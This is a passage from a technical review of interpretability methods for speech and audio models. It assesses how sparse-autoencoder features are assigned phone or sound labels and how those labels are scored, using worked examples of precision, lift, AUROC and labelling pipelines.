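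1 − (1 − p)^m

If each is right half the time, one feature gives an accuracy of 0.50, three give 0.88, four give 0.94 and five give about 0.97. So fewer than five such features per frame would match the published results. About 50 features are active on an average frame, though the paper does not report how many of them have phone labels.

Real features are not independent, and several may be wrong on the same frames, which would lower these figures. Even so, there is no penalty for wrong labels. If the features active on an /s/ frame are labelled /s/, /z/, /t/ and /f/, the frame counts as correct, although nobody could tell from those labels which phone was present.

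The 50 per cent rule limits this problem somewhat, because each label must be right on most of the feature's active frames in the labelling clips. But the rule sets no minimum number of examples, so a feature that fired only during a single /s/, for four frames in a row, would be labelled /s/ because all four frames matched. Aparin and colleagues do not say whether the test clips are separate from the labelling clips. If they are the same, such a feature would pass the test automatically.

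Nearly every frame has at least one active feature with the right label. This is some evidence that the dictionary covers most phones, but not much evidence about whether any given feature responds to only one. The test would be more informative if it made a single prediction per frame, such as the label of the most active labelled feature. Repeating the test with labels shuffled among the features would also help, because a shuffled score of 0.7, for instance, would make 0.92 much less impressive.

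### A stricter count for a single feature

Suppose a corpus has 20,000 frames, of which 1,000 are /s/. A feature fires on 200 frames, and 120 of those are /s/.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 120 / 200 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 120 / 1,000 | 0.12 |
| F1 | 2 × 0.60 × 0.12 / (0.60 + 0.12) | 0.20 |
| Lift | 0.60 / 0.05 | 12 |

Precision is the share of the feature's active frames that are /s/, and it is the number most directly relevant to monosemanticity. Here it is above 50 per cent, so the feature would get the label /s/ under Aparin and colleagues' rule.

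Recall is the share of all /s/ frames on which the feature fires. With a recall of 0.12, the feature misses 88 per cent of them, so "fires on /s/" would be a poor prediction of its behaviour. A feature with low recall can still be monosemantic, for example if it responds to one specific kind of /s/.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. It is useful for finding features that could serve as phone detectors, but an F1 of 0.20 alone would not show whether the feature fires on too many other phones or on too few examples of /s/.

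Lift is precision divided by the base rate, which is 5 per cent here. If the feature fired at random, about 10 of its 200 active frames would be /s/. It has 120, so its lift is 12. The same precision gives a higher lift for rarer phones. A precision of 0.60 would be a lift of only 3 for a phone that filled 20 per cent of the corpus, but 600 for one that filled 0.1 per cent. Lift can therefore mislead when a phone is rare, because a feature with a precision of only 0.06 on the rarer phone would have a lift of 60, even though 94 per cent of its active frames were outside that phone.

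None of these measures describes the other 80 frames. If 75 of them are /z/, the feature probably responds to a kind of hissing sound, and nearly all its activity fits one natural class. If the 80 are spread across vowels, /m/ and silence, the feature is either noisy or polysemantic. Publishing the full distribution of phones for each feature would let readers tell the two cases apart.

Neighbouring frames usually belong to the same phone, so 120 frames are much less evidence than 120 separate examples. If each /s/ lasts four frames, the corpus has 250 /s/ sounds. The feature's 120 hits could cover every frame of 30 of them (12 per cent) or only the first frame of 120 (48 per cent). Frame-level recall is 0.12 in both cases. Counting whole phones as well as frames distinguishes a feature that fires throughout a few /s/ sounds from one that fires briefly at the start of many.

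### Affricates and broad features in HuBERT

Parra (2025), in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, avoided alignment errors by using TIMIT. Parra trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on about 762,000 frames from the last perceptron block of a large HuBERT model. The block outputs 1,024 numbers per frame, and Parra set the penalty so that about 3 per cent of the features would be active at a time.

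Parra then took the features whose activations varied most and averaged each one's activation over broad classes of phones. Features 3233, 385, 2026 and 3623 were more selective for affricates (in English, "ch" and "j"). Some others had higher averages on stops (consonants such as /p/ and /t/) than on vowels. Features 1627, 3320 and 170 were active in every class, and Parra considered them polysemantic.

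Averaging a feature's activation over broad classes favours small classes, which may partly explain why affricates stand out. A feature that fires at 5 on the vowel of "see" and on nothing else averages only 0.5 over vowels if that vowel makes up a tenth of all vowel frames. A feature that fires at 2 on every affricate frame averages 2 over affricates, so it would look more selective, even though the vowel feature fires more strongly and responds to a single phone.

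A feature that is active in every phone class is not necessarily polysemantic. A feature that tracked the speaker's pitch or detected a particular voice would fire on many kinds of phone while responding to one thing. Parra's results are good evidence that some features are more active on certain kinds of consonant, but weaker evidence that the broad features are polysemantic. Parra notes that the study covers only one layer and one small collection.

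### Why a good feature can get a poor phone score

Some features respond to one phone but fire before or after it. Bharadwaj and colleagues predicted the properties of the previous phone from the current frame with a linear map, and *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* found that such models encode neighbouring phones in separate directions from the current one. A sparse autoencoder could therefore learn a feature that fires when the previous phone was /s/. It would look polysemantic because it would fire on whatever phones follow /s/. Scoring each feature against the previous and next phones as well as the current one would reveal such features, and shifting the labels by a few frames in each direction would reveal a constant delay.

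Timing is harder to measure in speech generators because their time steps are longer. Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot locate the onset of a sound more precisely than CosyVoice3's 40-millisecond tokens allow. Qwen3-TTS, another speech generator, has about 12 time steps per second. Each lasts about 83 milliseconds, the same as an average TIMIT phone. Many steps will therefore contain parts of two phones, and a single phone label will fit them poorly.

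Phones also overlap, because speakers begin to shape the next phone before they finish the current one, which phoneticians call coarticulation. A vowel before /n/ is often nasal towards its end, so a feature for nasal sounds may fire there and be counted as an error. The boundary between phones is also partly a convention. Bharadwaj and colleagues' segmenter missed 57 per cent of the boundaries between two vowels or between a vowel and a sound like /w/, probably because the change is gradual. One remedy is to score only the centre frame of each phone, where the label is most reliable. This would discard most of the evidence for features that respond to transitions, so it makes sense to report scores for both the centre frames and all frames.

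Dictionary labels hide differences in pronunciation. The /t/ in "top" comes with a puff of air, while in American English the one in "water" is a quick tap that sounds more like /d/. These variants are called allophones, and ARPAbet has one symbol for both. A feature for the tap would have its activity split between /t/ and /d/ and might miss the 50 per cent threshold for either. TIMIT's finer labels separate the near-silent closure of a stop from the burst that follows, so a feature for bursts can be recognised. MFA also offers a more detailed phone set that distinguishes some allophones. Properties of articulation can also serve as labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues take theirs from PanPhon, a library that describes more than 5,000 speech sounds by 21 properties, such as voicing.

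Low recall often has a different cause: several features share a phone. The vowel features mentioned earlier, which fire on only some instances of their vowel, may be an example. Aparin and colleagues had to remove hundreds of features to erase one spoken vowel from HuBERT. *A Native-Reference Phone-Class Geometry for Second-Language Pronunciation Analysis* (2026) uses forced alignment to define narrower classes that could describe such features. Its diphone classes specify a phone and the one before it, and its triphone classes also specify the one after it.

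In the example above, suppose 130 of the 1,000 /s/ frames come between a vowel and /t/, as in "best", and 117 of the feature's 120 hits are among them. The feature's recall is 0.12 for /s/ overall but 0.90 for /s/ in that context, so the label "/s/ between a vowel and /t/" fits the feature much better than "/s/". But 40 phones give up to 64,000 triphones, and a search through that many classes will find some good matches by luck. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the class on half of the recordings and scoring it on the other half.

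Silence causes the opposite problem by making scores too high. It may be the most common label in a speech corpus, and it is usually easy to recognise. If silence fills 20 per cent of the frames and the features identify it perfectly, an overall accuracy of 0.90 means 0.875 on speech. Aparin and colleagues do not say whether silence counts in their test. *Comparison of sEMG Encoding Accuracy Across Speech Modes* drops silence at the beginning and end of recordings for this reason. Calculating accuracy for each phone separately, then averaging over phones, would also stop silence and common vowels from dominating the score.

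### Phones and acoustic properties

A feature with a high phone score may respond to how the phone sounds rather than to the phone itself. An /s/ has much more high-frequency energy than most phones, so a feature that only measured high-frequency energy would have good precision on /s/. It would also fire on hissing steam, but counting its activations only on speech would miss this.

Sparse autoencoders do not automatically separate phonetic information from speaker information. *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* (Guta, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained them on the speech models WavLM and SPEAR. Separate classifiers trained on the ordinary sparse features recognised phones with an error rate of 6 to 7 per cent and identified almost every speaker. The researchers then divided the features of a modified autoencoder into two groups, training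 one to recognise phones and the other to recognise speakers, emotion, pitch and energy. The speaker could still be identified from the phone group 99.8 per cent of the time. This fell only when they also penalised the phone group for containing speaker information, which reduced it to between 0.6 and 6.2 per cent for SPEAR.

Loudness was harder to remove than pitch. On podcast speech, pitch estimates from the penalised phone groups correlated with the true values at only 0.08 to 0.24, but energy estimates still correlated at 0.78 to 0.90. This is probably because loudness helps distinguish phones, as vowels tend to be louder than consonants. For some features, there may be no clear way to choose between a phone label and an acoustic one.

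The simplest way to look for an acoustic pattern is to average the spectrogram windows around a feature's active frames. Aparin and colleagues found HuBERT's features for the beginning and end of speech this way, after narrowing the search to the five features whose activation frequency differed most between speech and other audio. Phone labels would describe both features badly. Speech can begin with almost any phone, so the feature for its beginning (number 3249 in layer 11) would seem to respond to many unrelated phones.

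Averaging works well here because the pattern occurs at the same point in every window. Patterns that vary in timing or pitch blur when averaged. If half of a feature's windows contain /s/ and half contain /m/, the average will have energy at both high and low frequencies and resemble neither sound. Grouping similar windows before averaging would reveal such mixtures. Subtracting the average of randomly chosen speech windows would remove whatever is common to speech in general.

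Paek and colleagues measured acoustic properties directly, in music rather than speech. They trained sparse autoencoders on the compressed representations of three audio models, using about 31 hours of singing, choral music, drums, guitar and piano. They then measured three properties over time:

- Pitch came from an automatic pitch tracker, and they sorted it into 66 semitone steps.
- Loudness was the root-mean-square level of the waveform over short windows, in 20 equal bins.
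- For timbre, they used the spectral centroid, the average frequency of the sound weighted by how strong each frequency is. It also had 20 bins, and higher values generally sound brighter.

For each property, a trained linear classifier predicts the bin from all the sparse features. If f_j is the activation of feature j and W_kj its weight for bin k, the feature contributes W_kj · f_j to the score for that bin. The weights therefore show which features count towards, say, a high pitch.

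| Property | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.75–0.87 |
| Loudness, EnCodec | 0.56–0.63 |
| Loudness, the other two models | 0.17–0.49 |
| Timbre | 0.17–0.46 |

Choosing bins uniformly at random would score about 0.015 for pitch and 0.05 for the others, so all three properties are present to some degree. The low scores may understate how much, because a prediction one bin away counts as just as wrong as one ten bins away. The scores are also hard to judge without knowing how common each bin is, because equal-width bins can fill very unevenly. If half of all frames fell into one loudness bin, always choosing that bin would score 0.50.

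A more serious limitation is that the classifier uses thousands of features at once, so it can predict pitch well even if no single feature represents pitch. In *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models*, Diwan, Harwath and Choi (2026) tested how much this matters for 55 automatically measured properties, including pitch, energy, noise and speaking rate, in six speech generators. For each property, they trained one classifier on all the features and others on only the few that best separated the two classes. They compared these features with random directions and principal components (the directions along which the model's activity varies most).

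With all features, random directions predicted these properties better on average than sparse features. High accuracy from a full linear map is therefore not evidence that the sparse features are meaningful. With only two features, pitch, energy and gender were still easy to predict in Qwen3-TTS, while speaking rate and many spectral properties needed far more. Even then, sparse features had the best average for measured properties in only one of the six generators. These small classifiers are a better basis for labels, because if one or two features predict a property well, they can reasonably be named after it.

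A feature named this way can still do something other than what its name suggests. In layer 19 of Qwen3-TTS, two features predicted the duration of an utterance well, but Diwan and colleagues found that adding them to the model's activity barely changed the duration. At least under this intervention, the features track duration without controlling it.

Researchers can separate a phone from its acoustics by holding one constant and varying the other. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) compares pairs of recordings in which the same speaker says the same or nearly the same words with different emotions or intonation. The phones in each pair are almost identical, so a large difference in a feature's activation must come from the manner of speaking. The paper finds that some of the features that most influenced an audio-language model's judgement of emotion follow acoustic cues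 known to signal vocal excitement. A phone feature should instead respond similarly to both recordings in a pair.

Where matched recordings are not available, regression can help separate phonetic from acoustic explanations of a feature. It predicts the feature's activation from the phone labels alone, from acoustic measurements alone, and from both together. Suppose the phones explain 40 per cent of the variance, the acoustics 35 per cent, and both together 45 per cent. Then 10 per cent is explained only by the phones, 5 per cent only by the acoustics, and the remaining 30 per cent by either. The labels "/s/" and "high-frequency hiss" would be nearly equally good, and only sounds that fit one label but not the other, such as steam or a muffled /s/, could decide between them.

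## Writing labels with audio captioning and audio-language models

Phone alignments cannot label a feature that fires on barking or applause, or one that fires on an accent or a sob in speech. A person could listen to clips that activate the feature and write a label, but this takes too long. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (Singh, Cherep and Maes, 2025) estimates the listening time for one sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features. If only 1 per cent of them were worth labelling, playing ten 10-second clips for each would take 18 hours, not counting the time to think about what the clips have in common.

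Most automatic methods select a few clips that strongly activate the feature, use a captioning model to describe each clip in a sentence or two, and ask a language model to write down what the captions share. The language model receives only text, so the label cannot contain anything that the captions left out.

### Audio Network Dissection

Wu, Lin and Weng (2024) introduced this approach for audio in *AND* (Audio Network Dissection). They applied it to neurons in two sound classifiers, AST and BEATs, using clips from ESC-50, a collection with 50 classes of sound such as church bells and breaking glass.

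Wu and colleagues first used SALMONN, an audio-language model, to describe every clip in the collection. For each neuron, they took the captions of the five clips that activated it most and the five that activated it least. Llama 2, a language model, then summarised each group as a list of common points. They deleted any point in the high-activation list that closely resembled one in the low-activation list (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between the two sentences). In one example, this removed "no background noise", which was true of both groups and so didn't help identify what activated the neuron.

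They also tried choosing each label from a fixed list. For each candidate, such as "church bells", they measured how similar the phrase was to every clip's caption, which gives one score per clip. The label is the candidate whose scores best follow the neuron's activations across the clips. This method uses the whole collection, including clips with weak activations.

Wu and colleagues checked the fixed-list labels on the last layer of each classifier, where every neuron corresponds to one class and the right label is known. "Frozen" means they trained only the last layer of BEATs on ESC-50.

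| How the label was chosen | AST | BEATs, fine-tuned | BEATs, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing class names with captions | 100% | 76% | 58% |
| Comparing class names with the audio, using CLAP | 96% | 74% | 46% |
| Asking Llama 2 to pick a class from the written summary | 72% | 52% | 16% |

The 100 per cent overstates how reliable the method is, because Wu and colleagues tried five formulas for comparing the two sets of numbers and reported the best one for each model. On AST, comparing names with captions scored 100 per cent with one formula and 2 per cent, or chance for 50 classes, with another. Nobody can choose the formula this way for a hidden layer, because the right answers are unknown.

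Only the last row of the table depends on a written summary, and it has the lowest scores. Most later pipelines also depend on one. The scores may be low partly because Llama 2 has difficulty picking one name out of 50. Still, five captions and a summary probably contain less information about a neuron than its activations on the whole collection.

Wu and colleagues themselves rated the descriptions of 120 hidden-layer AST neurons from 1 to 5, after crowd workers had given unsatisfactory answers. The written summaries averaged 3.49, compared with 3.24 for labels chosen by comparing captions and 2.73 for labels chosen with CLAP. These scores are moderate, and the raters had a stake in the result. A more objective check against the recordings found that neurons with "loud" in their descriptions had louder top clips, and those with "high-pitched" had somewhat higher-pitched ones. The words therefore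 fit the clips, but the neurons may have responded to something else that the clips shared.

A language model asked what some captions have in common will nearly always find something, even if the clips have little to do with each other. In one of their examples, a neuron's top five clips were of church bells, an alarm clock, a creaking door and two bursts of clapping. The summary described the clips as loud, clear, of high quality and suitable for video games or films. It also listed a croaking frog, apparently because the captioning model mistook the door for one.

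### Versions for sparse features

Later studies kept the general plan but changed the audio, the models and sometimes the number of steps.

| Study | Model under study | Audio for one feature | Describes the audio | Writes the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | AST and BEATs (neurons) | 5 whole clips | SALMONN-13B | Llama-2-chat-13B |
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper and HuBERT | 2-second pieces joined from active frames | A small captioning model | GPT-4o mini |
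| Faisal and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio | 4 whole clips | SeaLLM-Audio-7B | Llama-3-70B |
| Singh and colleagues | MusicGen, a music generator | 10 clips joined together | Gemini Flash 1.5 | The same model, in one step |
| Koriagin and colleagues | CosyVoice3 | 1-second clips | Gemini 3.0 Pro | The same model, in one step |

Captions of whole clips can be reused for every neuron or feature. SALMONN took about 40 hours on one graphics processor to caption ESC-50, but Wu and colleagues could then use those captions for some 55,000 neurons in AST. Aparin and colleagues assembled different pieces for each feature, so every feature needs its own captions. The disadvantage of whole-clip captions is that they describe the entire recording, even if the feature fired on only a tenth of a second of it.

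A multimodal language model given the audio directly can compare the clips themselves, so captions no longer limit the labels. Singh and colleagues joined the ten clips with the highest mean activation and asked Gemini for a set of tags with confidence scores, an overall label and a description. They discarded features that were active in fewer than 1 per cent or more than 25 per cent of the music tracks.

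As an alternative, they used Essentia, a software library whose classifiers assign music tags from fixed lists. By CLAP similarity, the Essentia tags fitted the clips better overall than Gemini's labels, though the two overlapped considerably. In a listening study, 80 people picked the best of several candidate labels and rated their confidence. Their average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for Essentia and 3.19 for Gemini. However, a fixed list of tags only works for features that fit one of them. Singh and colleagues also labelled some features by hand as "Single Instrument, Single Note" and "Oscillating Bell-like Timbres", which a list of genres and instruments is unlikely to include.

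They also compared four versions of Gemini, and the oldest, Flash 1.5, had the highest CLAP scores. Flash 1.5 may have described the music best, but CLAP could also give higher scores to plain labels than to more detailed ones, even when the detailed ones are better. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that CLAP has significant limitations as a measure of label quality.

### Naming accuracy in AR&D

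Faisal and colleagues labelled only the 5,000 features with the highest monosemanticity scores. For each of a feature's four clips, they asked SeaLLM-Audio for a detailed caption, then asked Llama 3 to describe the "common sound-related concept" in the four captions. They compared the resulting names with reference concepts from FSD50K:

| Layer of Qwen2-Audio | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
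| 5 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 26 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

As in the comparison of ranking rules, one-to-one pairs with a CLAP similarity above 0.7 count as matches. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing two lists, chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. With M matches among P names and R references,

precision = M / P, recall = M / R

Suppose the names are "a dog barking", "dogs barking outside" and "heavy rain", and the references are "bark", "rain" and "trumpet". "Heavy rain" matches "rain", and one of the dog names matches "bark". The other dog name has no match, because "bark" is already taken and "trumpet" is not similar enough. Two of the three names and two of the three references are matched, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67.

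This measures whether the list of names resembles the list of reference concepts, not whether each name belongs to its feature. Shuffling the names among the features at random would leave the F1 unchanged but make nearly every label wrong. One could probably get a good score without any features by captioning a varied selection of FSD50K clips.

The score can also penalize good labels. The second dog name in the example counts as an error, but it could be a good label, since large dictionaries often have several features for similar sounds. FSD50K is a collection of sound events, so a correct name for an emotion in speech may have no reference to match.

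The number of names is also puzzling. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of names to references, which is about 1.2 at layer 26. If the references were FSD50K's 200 classes, there would be only about 240 names, far fewer than the 5,000 features. Faisal and colleagues may have merged duplicate names or matched names to references differently, but they do not explain this.

Features in deeper layers seem easier to name, since the F1 score rises from 0.49 to 0.60. But if the apparent mistake in the paper's tables is in these row labels, the rise might be due to dictionary size instead of depth.

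### Text, audio or both

A feature in CosyVoice3 can fire on text, speech or both, so Koriagin and colleagues used each feature's 20 strongest positions to decide what evidence to give Gemini. If at least 80 per cent of those positions were speech tokens, Gemini received only audio clips. If at most 20 per cent were, it received only text, with the active token marked. Features in between were "mixed", and Gemini received both.

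In layer 20, about 74 per cent of the features were audio features, 22 per cent were text and 4 per cent were mixed. In layer 12, 47 per cent were mixed, and in the final layer, 83 per cent were text features. The type of evidence behind a typical label therefore varies greatly between layers.

The cut-offs are simple but can hide part of what a feature does. A feature with 16 speech positions and 4 text positions would get a label based on the speech alone, even though a fifth of its strongest activations are on text.

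The prompt for audio features addressed several problems with ordinary captioning. It specified that the relevant moment was near the middle of the clip, gave each activation's strength relative to the feature's peak, and included contrast clips from unrelated features. Gemini had to write one specific sentence about an "acoustic, phonetic, or prosodic property" (prosody is the rhythm, stress and intonation of speech).

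Some labels were much more specific than an ordinary caption, including the consonant /k/, the sound sequence "/if/ or /ef/", laughter, and screaming with heavy breathing. One mixed feature responded to the word "middle" in both text and speech. Other labels, such as "/ohl/" and "/ing/", look more like spellings than phonetic symbols. Gemini may have recognised the words in the clips and matched the letters they shared. This would often give a reasonable label but could miss how the speakers pronounced the words.

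### How "ba" became "a man is speaking"

The "ba" feature that Aparin and colleagues found shows how a specific sound can end up with a general label. If each "ba" lasted about a fifth of a second, a 2-second clip of joined frames would contain roughly ten in a row, without the words they came from.

A captioning model then described each piece. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built this model in *Efficient Audio Captioning with Encoder-Level Knowledge Distillation* as a small, fast copy of a larger one, with 11 million parameters instead of 170 million. They trained it on AudioCaps, which has over 50,000 captioned clips of everyday sounds, on Clotho, which has about 6,000, and on uncaptioned recordings that the larger model described. Captions in such collections usually indicate that someone is speaking but leave out the syllables. The 10-second training segments also came from ordinary recordings,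 which sound very different from ten spliced syllables.

In the last step, GPT-4o mini summarized what the captions shared. If they all described a man speaking, it could not have recovered the "ba" from them. Even if one caption had mentioned a repeated syllable, the summary would probably have left it out.

Aparin and colleagues blame the captioning model's training data. The joined fragments may also have sounded like conversation, as with the vowel features, although this label mentions only one man. The captioning model's small size is a less likely cause, since the model scored 63.7 on AudioCaps using FENSE, an automatic measure of caption quality, and the larger model scored only 64.2. A larger model with similar training would probably also have described a man speaking.

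The same pipeline produced the labels "ringing alarms", "high-pitched beeping", "birds chirping" and "guitar playing", which are the kinds of sound that captioning collections describe. Most of these sounds also remain fairly recognisable after splicing. For example, a fragment of a steady beep still sounds like a beep. Aparin and colleagues present the four as sounds missing from the dataset's own annotations. This seems doubtful for alarms, because their reference set included ESC-50, which has a class for alarm clocks.

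### How well current models recognise phones and voices

A better audio-language model might have recognised the "ba". *PEDBench* (Shi, Rackauckas and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately such models transcribe English phones, including deliberate mispronunciations. The test is useful for feature labelling because a model that merely recognises the word and writes its usual pronunciation will get the mispronounced phones wrong.

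Three adults with training in phonetics recorded 1,188 single words with scripted errors. Shi and colleagues also generated synthetic recordings in which the same mispronounced word appeared alone, in a sentence and in a longer passage. In the table, the phone error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra phones divided by the true number of phones. ZIPA-CTC is a specialised phone recogniser.

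| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-Audio-1.5 | ZIPA-CTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone error rate, acted words | 10.5% | 9.3% | 10.4% |
| Mispronounced phones transcribed as the expected ones, acted words | 21.0% | 12.8% | 9.2% |
| Mispronunciations correctly identified, synthetic single words | 72% | 72% | 79% |
| The same, in sentences | 24% | 58% | 82% |
| The same, in passages | 16% | 49% | 85% |

On single words, the two commercial models made about as many errors as the specialised recogniser. If a labelling model named the relevant phone correctly in 90 per cent of clips, and its errors were independent, it would be right in at least three of five clips 99 per cent of the time. That would be enough to label most phone features in clear adult speech.

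The errors are not independent, however. Gemini transcribed about a fifth of the mispronounced phones as the expected ones, and it identified far fewer mispronunciations when there was more speech around them. ZIPA-CTC did not have this problem, so the recordings still contained the information. Gemini may rely more on what it has learned about words when it has more context. For a feature that responds to the quick tap in the American pronunciation of "water", Gemini might write /t/ for every clip, and voting between clips would not correct this.

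Open models were less accurate. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had a phone error rate of 24.6 per cent on the acted words, and Audio Flamingo 3 had 27.5 per cent. All the models did worse on children's speech, with error rates of 31 per cent for Gemini and 52 per cent for GPT-Audio.

The results for other languages are mixed. *PRiSM* (Bharadwaj, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Omni, using an error rate that gives partial credit for similar phones and can exceed 100 when a model adds extra phones. On varieties of English, Gemini averaged 13.7 and Qwen3-Omni 12.0, compared with 10.6 for the best specialised recognisers. On less common languages, they averaged 53.8 and 105.4, compared with about 19 to 22 for the specialised recognisers. Gemini's average was high largely because its error rate on one collection was 105.3. On another collection, which covers 95 languages,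 its error rate was 19.7, only slightly worse than the specialised recognisers.

Neither benchmark asks models to name voice qualities such as breathiness or creak. The closest evidence comes from PRiSM's tests on speech disorders and accents. Gemini answered without any training examples, and the researchers compared it with classifiers that they had trained on the internal activity of Whisper Small:

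| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Classifier on Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting speech disorders in children (F1) | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Identifying the first language of people reading English (F1) | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| The same, in conversation (F1) | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Ranking English speakers with dysarthria by intelligibility (rank correlation) | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The comparison favours Whisper because its classifiers were trained on each task. Even so, in three of these four tests, Whisper Small's activations contained information that Gemini did not report. Whisper Small is also one of the models whose features Aparin and colleagues tried to label. A feature could respond consistently to a property that the labelling model cannot recognise well enough to name, and so get a vague label.

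### Possible improvements

Contrast clips are the most direct remedy for labels like "a man is speaking". If the labelling model also receives speech that does not activate the feature, it has to write a more specific label. The choice of contrast clips matters, though. Wu and colleagues used the five clips with the lowest activation, which makes sense for neurons, whose values vary from clip to clip. A sparse feature is exactly zero on most clips, so the "lowest" five are arbitrary. Koriagin and colleagues used clips from unrelated features, and these may be too easy to tell apart from the activating clips. For a feature that activates on "ba", good contrast clips would contain "pa", "da" and "bee" from the same speakers. Finding them requires phone labels, and each extra clip adds to the compute needed for labelling.

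Keeping the original recording around the active moment avoids splicing artifacts, but the labelling model must then be told which moment matters. A one-second clip contains about 12 phones of average length, so "near the middle" could refer to any of two or three of them. Giving exact times might help, but only if the model can locate sounds that precisely, which the phone transcription tests do not measure. The model may also miss details in longer clips, as Gemini missed most of the mispronunciations in sentences and passages. A sensible compromise would be to supply a short excerpt for the sound itself and a longer one for its context.

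Asking for phonetic properties takes almost no effort and probably helped Gemini produce labels such as /k/. But the question is leading, so a feature that responds to a microphone hum may get a phonetic label just because the prompt asked for one. Allowing the answer "no consistent property" would reduce this risk.

Researchers can also train the labelling model. After Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni on TIMIT, its phone error rate on the acted words fell from 24.6 to 8.9 per cent, and adding synthetic mispronunciations to the training data lowered it to 3.5 per cent. The synthetic words contained the same errors as the acted ones, so the last improvement came partly from training on the errors used in the test. On children's speech, the same kind of training reduced the error rate only from 41 to 26 per cent.

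For features that fire mainly in speech, it is probably better to give the language model text from a forced alignment. Each example could list the phones and words around the activation and mark the active phone, as researchers mark the active token when they label features of text models. The examples for a "ba" feature would then all show /b/ followed by the same vowel, and the language model would not need to recognise any sounds. This method requires transcripts, inherits the aligner's boundary errors, and cannot describe a voice, an emotion or a noise. Captions would still be necessary for those features, and for any feature whose marked phones had nothing in common.

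## Testing a label on sounds held back from labelling

A label can fit every clip the labelling model was given and still be wrong about the feature, because those clips may share a property by coincidence, or the property may be much broader than what the feature responds to. The label therefore needs to be tested on new sounds. If the label is "/k/", the feature should fire on new clips of /k/ and not on most others.

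### Simulation and detection

Audio researchers could borrow two tests from work on language models. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the older one, simulation, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller language model. GPT-4 then used each label to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of some text. A label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. OpenAI reported that most labels scored poorly, but that more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

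Even labels with high scores can describe their neurons poorly. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 labels that had scored at least 0.8 in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Only 64 per cent of the words and phrases that fitted a label activated its neuron, and only 50 per cent of those that activated the neuron fitted the label.

The simulation scores did not reveal this because each came from just ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", five random passages will include it about 0.5 per cent of the time, so the label will nearly always get a perfect score.

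Detection, which Paulo and colleagues introduced, is a simpler test. A judge (another language model) receives the label and a shuffled mix of activating and non-activating passages, and decides which passages fit the label. Detection used about 17,000 input tokens for 100 passages, compared with 105,000 to 497,000 for simulation. Scores from the two methods correlated about equally well with human ratings of the labels (rank correlations of 0.59 for detection and 0.60 for simulation). Randomly assigned labels had a median detection accuracy of 0.51, close to chance, compared with 0.74 for real labels.

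Detection is also much easier to adapt to sound than simulation, because it needs only one answer per clip. Simulation requires a number for every token, which is feasible when the judge can read the tokens one by one. In a sound clip, a judge can't hear where one token or frame ends and the next begins, but it would have to place each prediction to within 40 milliseconds for CosyVoice3, or 20 for Whisper. If a feature fired on frames 20 to 22 and the judge predicted 22 to 24, only one frame would overlap, even though the judge had recognised the right sound.

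The disadvantage of detection is that it hardly tests timing. Paulo and colleagues point out that a label can pass by describing the right kind of passage, even if it doesn't identify the token that activates the feature.

### The CosyVoice3 test

Koriagin and colleagues adapted detection to features that fire on text, speech or both:

1. Gemini writes the label from the five strongest of the feature's top 20 token positions.
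2. Lower-ranked positions supply the positive examples. The negatives come from other features.
3. Gemini receives the label and the shuffled examples, and rates each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits. A rating of 0 to 2 means no trace of the property, 5 or 6 means present but not prominent, and 9 or 10 means unmistakable.
4. The researchers compute AUROC from the ratings. They also compute balanced accuracy, using 5 as the cut-off between a "no" and a "yes" and averaging the share of positives and the share of negatives that Gemini got right.

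Suppose a feature has four positive clips, which the judge rates 9, 8, 6 and 4, and four negative clips, which it rates 7, 4, 3 and 2. AUROC compares every positive with every negative. A pair counts 1 if the positive has the higher rating, 0.5 if the two tie and 0 otherwise.

| | Negative rated 7 | Negative rated 4 | Negative rated 3 | Negative rated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive rated 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
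| Positive rated 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive rated 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive rated 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The total is 13.5 out of 16, so the AUROC is 0.84. If ratings of 5 and above count as "yes", the judge is right about three of the four positives and three of the four negatives, so balanced accuracy is 0.75. A stricter judge that rated every clip two points lower would have the same AUROC, because the clips would stay in the same order. Its balanced accuracy would fall to 0.625, because the positive rated 6 would drop below the cut-off.

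A simplified case helps with interpreting the published scores. Suppose the judge gives only two ratings, high and low. If h is the share of positives that it rates high and q is the share of negatives, then

AUROC = (1 + h − q) / 2

An AUROC of 0.75 could mean that the judge finds the labelled property in half of the positives and none of the negatives, or in all of the positives and half of the negatives.

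### Scores by layer and by feature

In layer 20, Koriagin and colleagues tested all 668 mixed features and equally large samples of text and audio features. They also scored labels in several other layers.

| Type of feature | AUROC, layer 20 | Range across the layers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.921 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Audio | 0.653 | 0.65–0.72 |
| Mixed | 0.558 | 0.53–0.69 |

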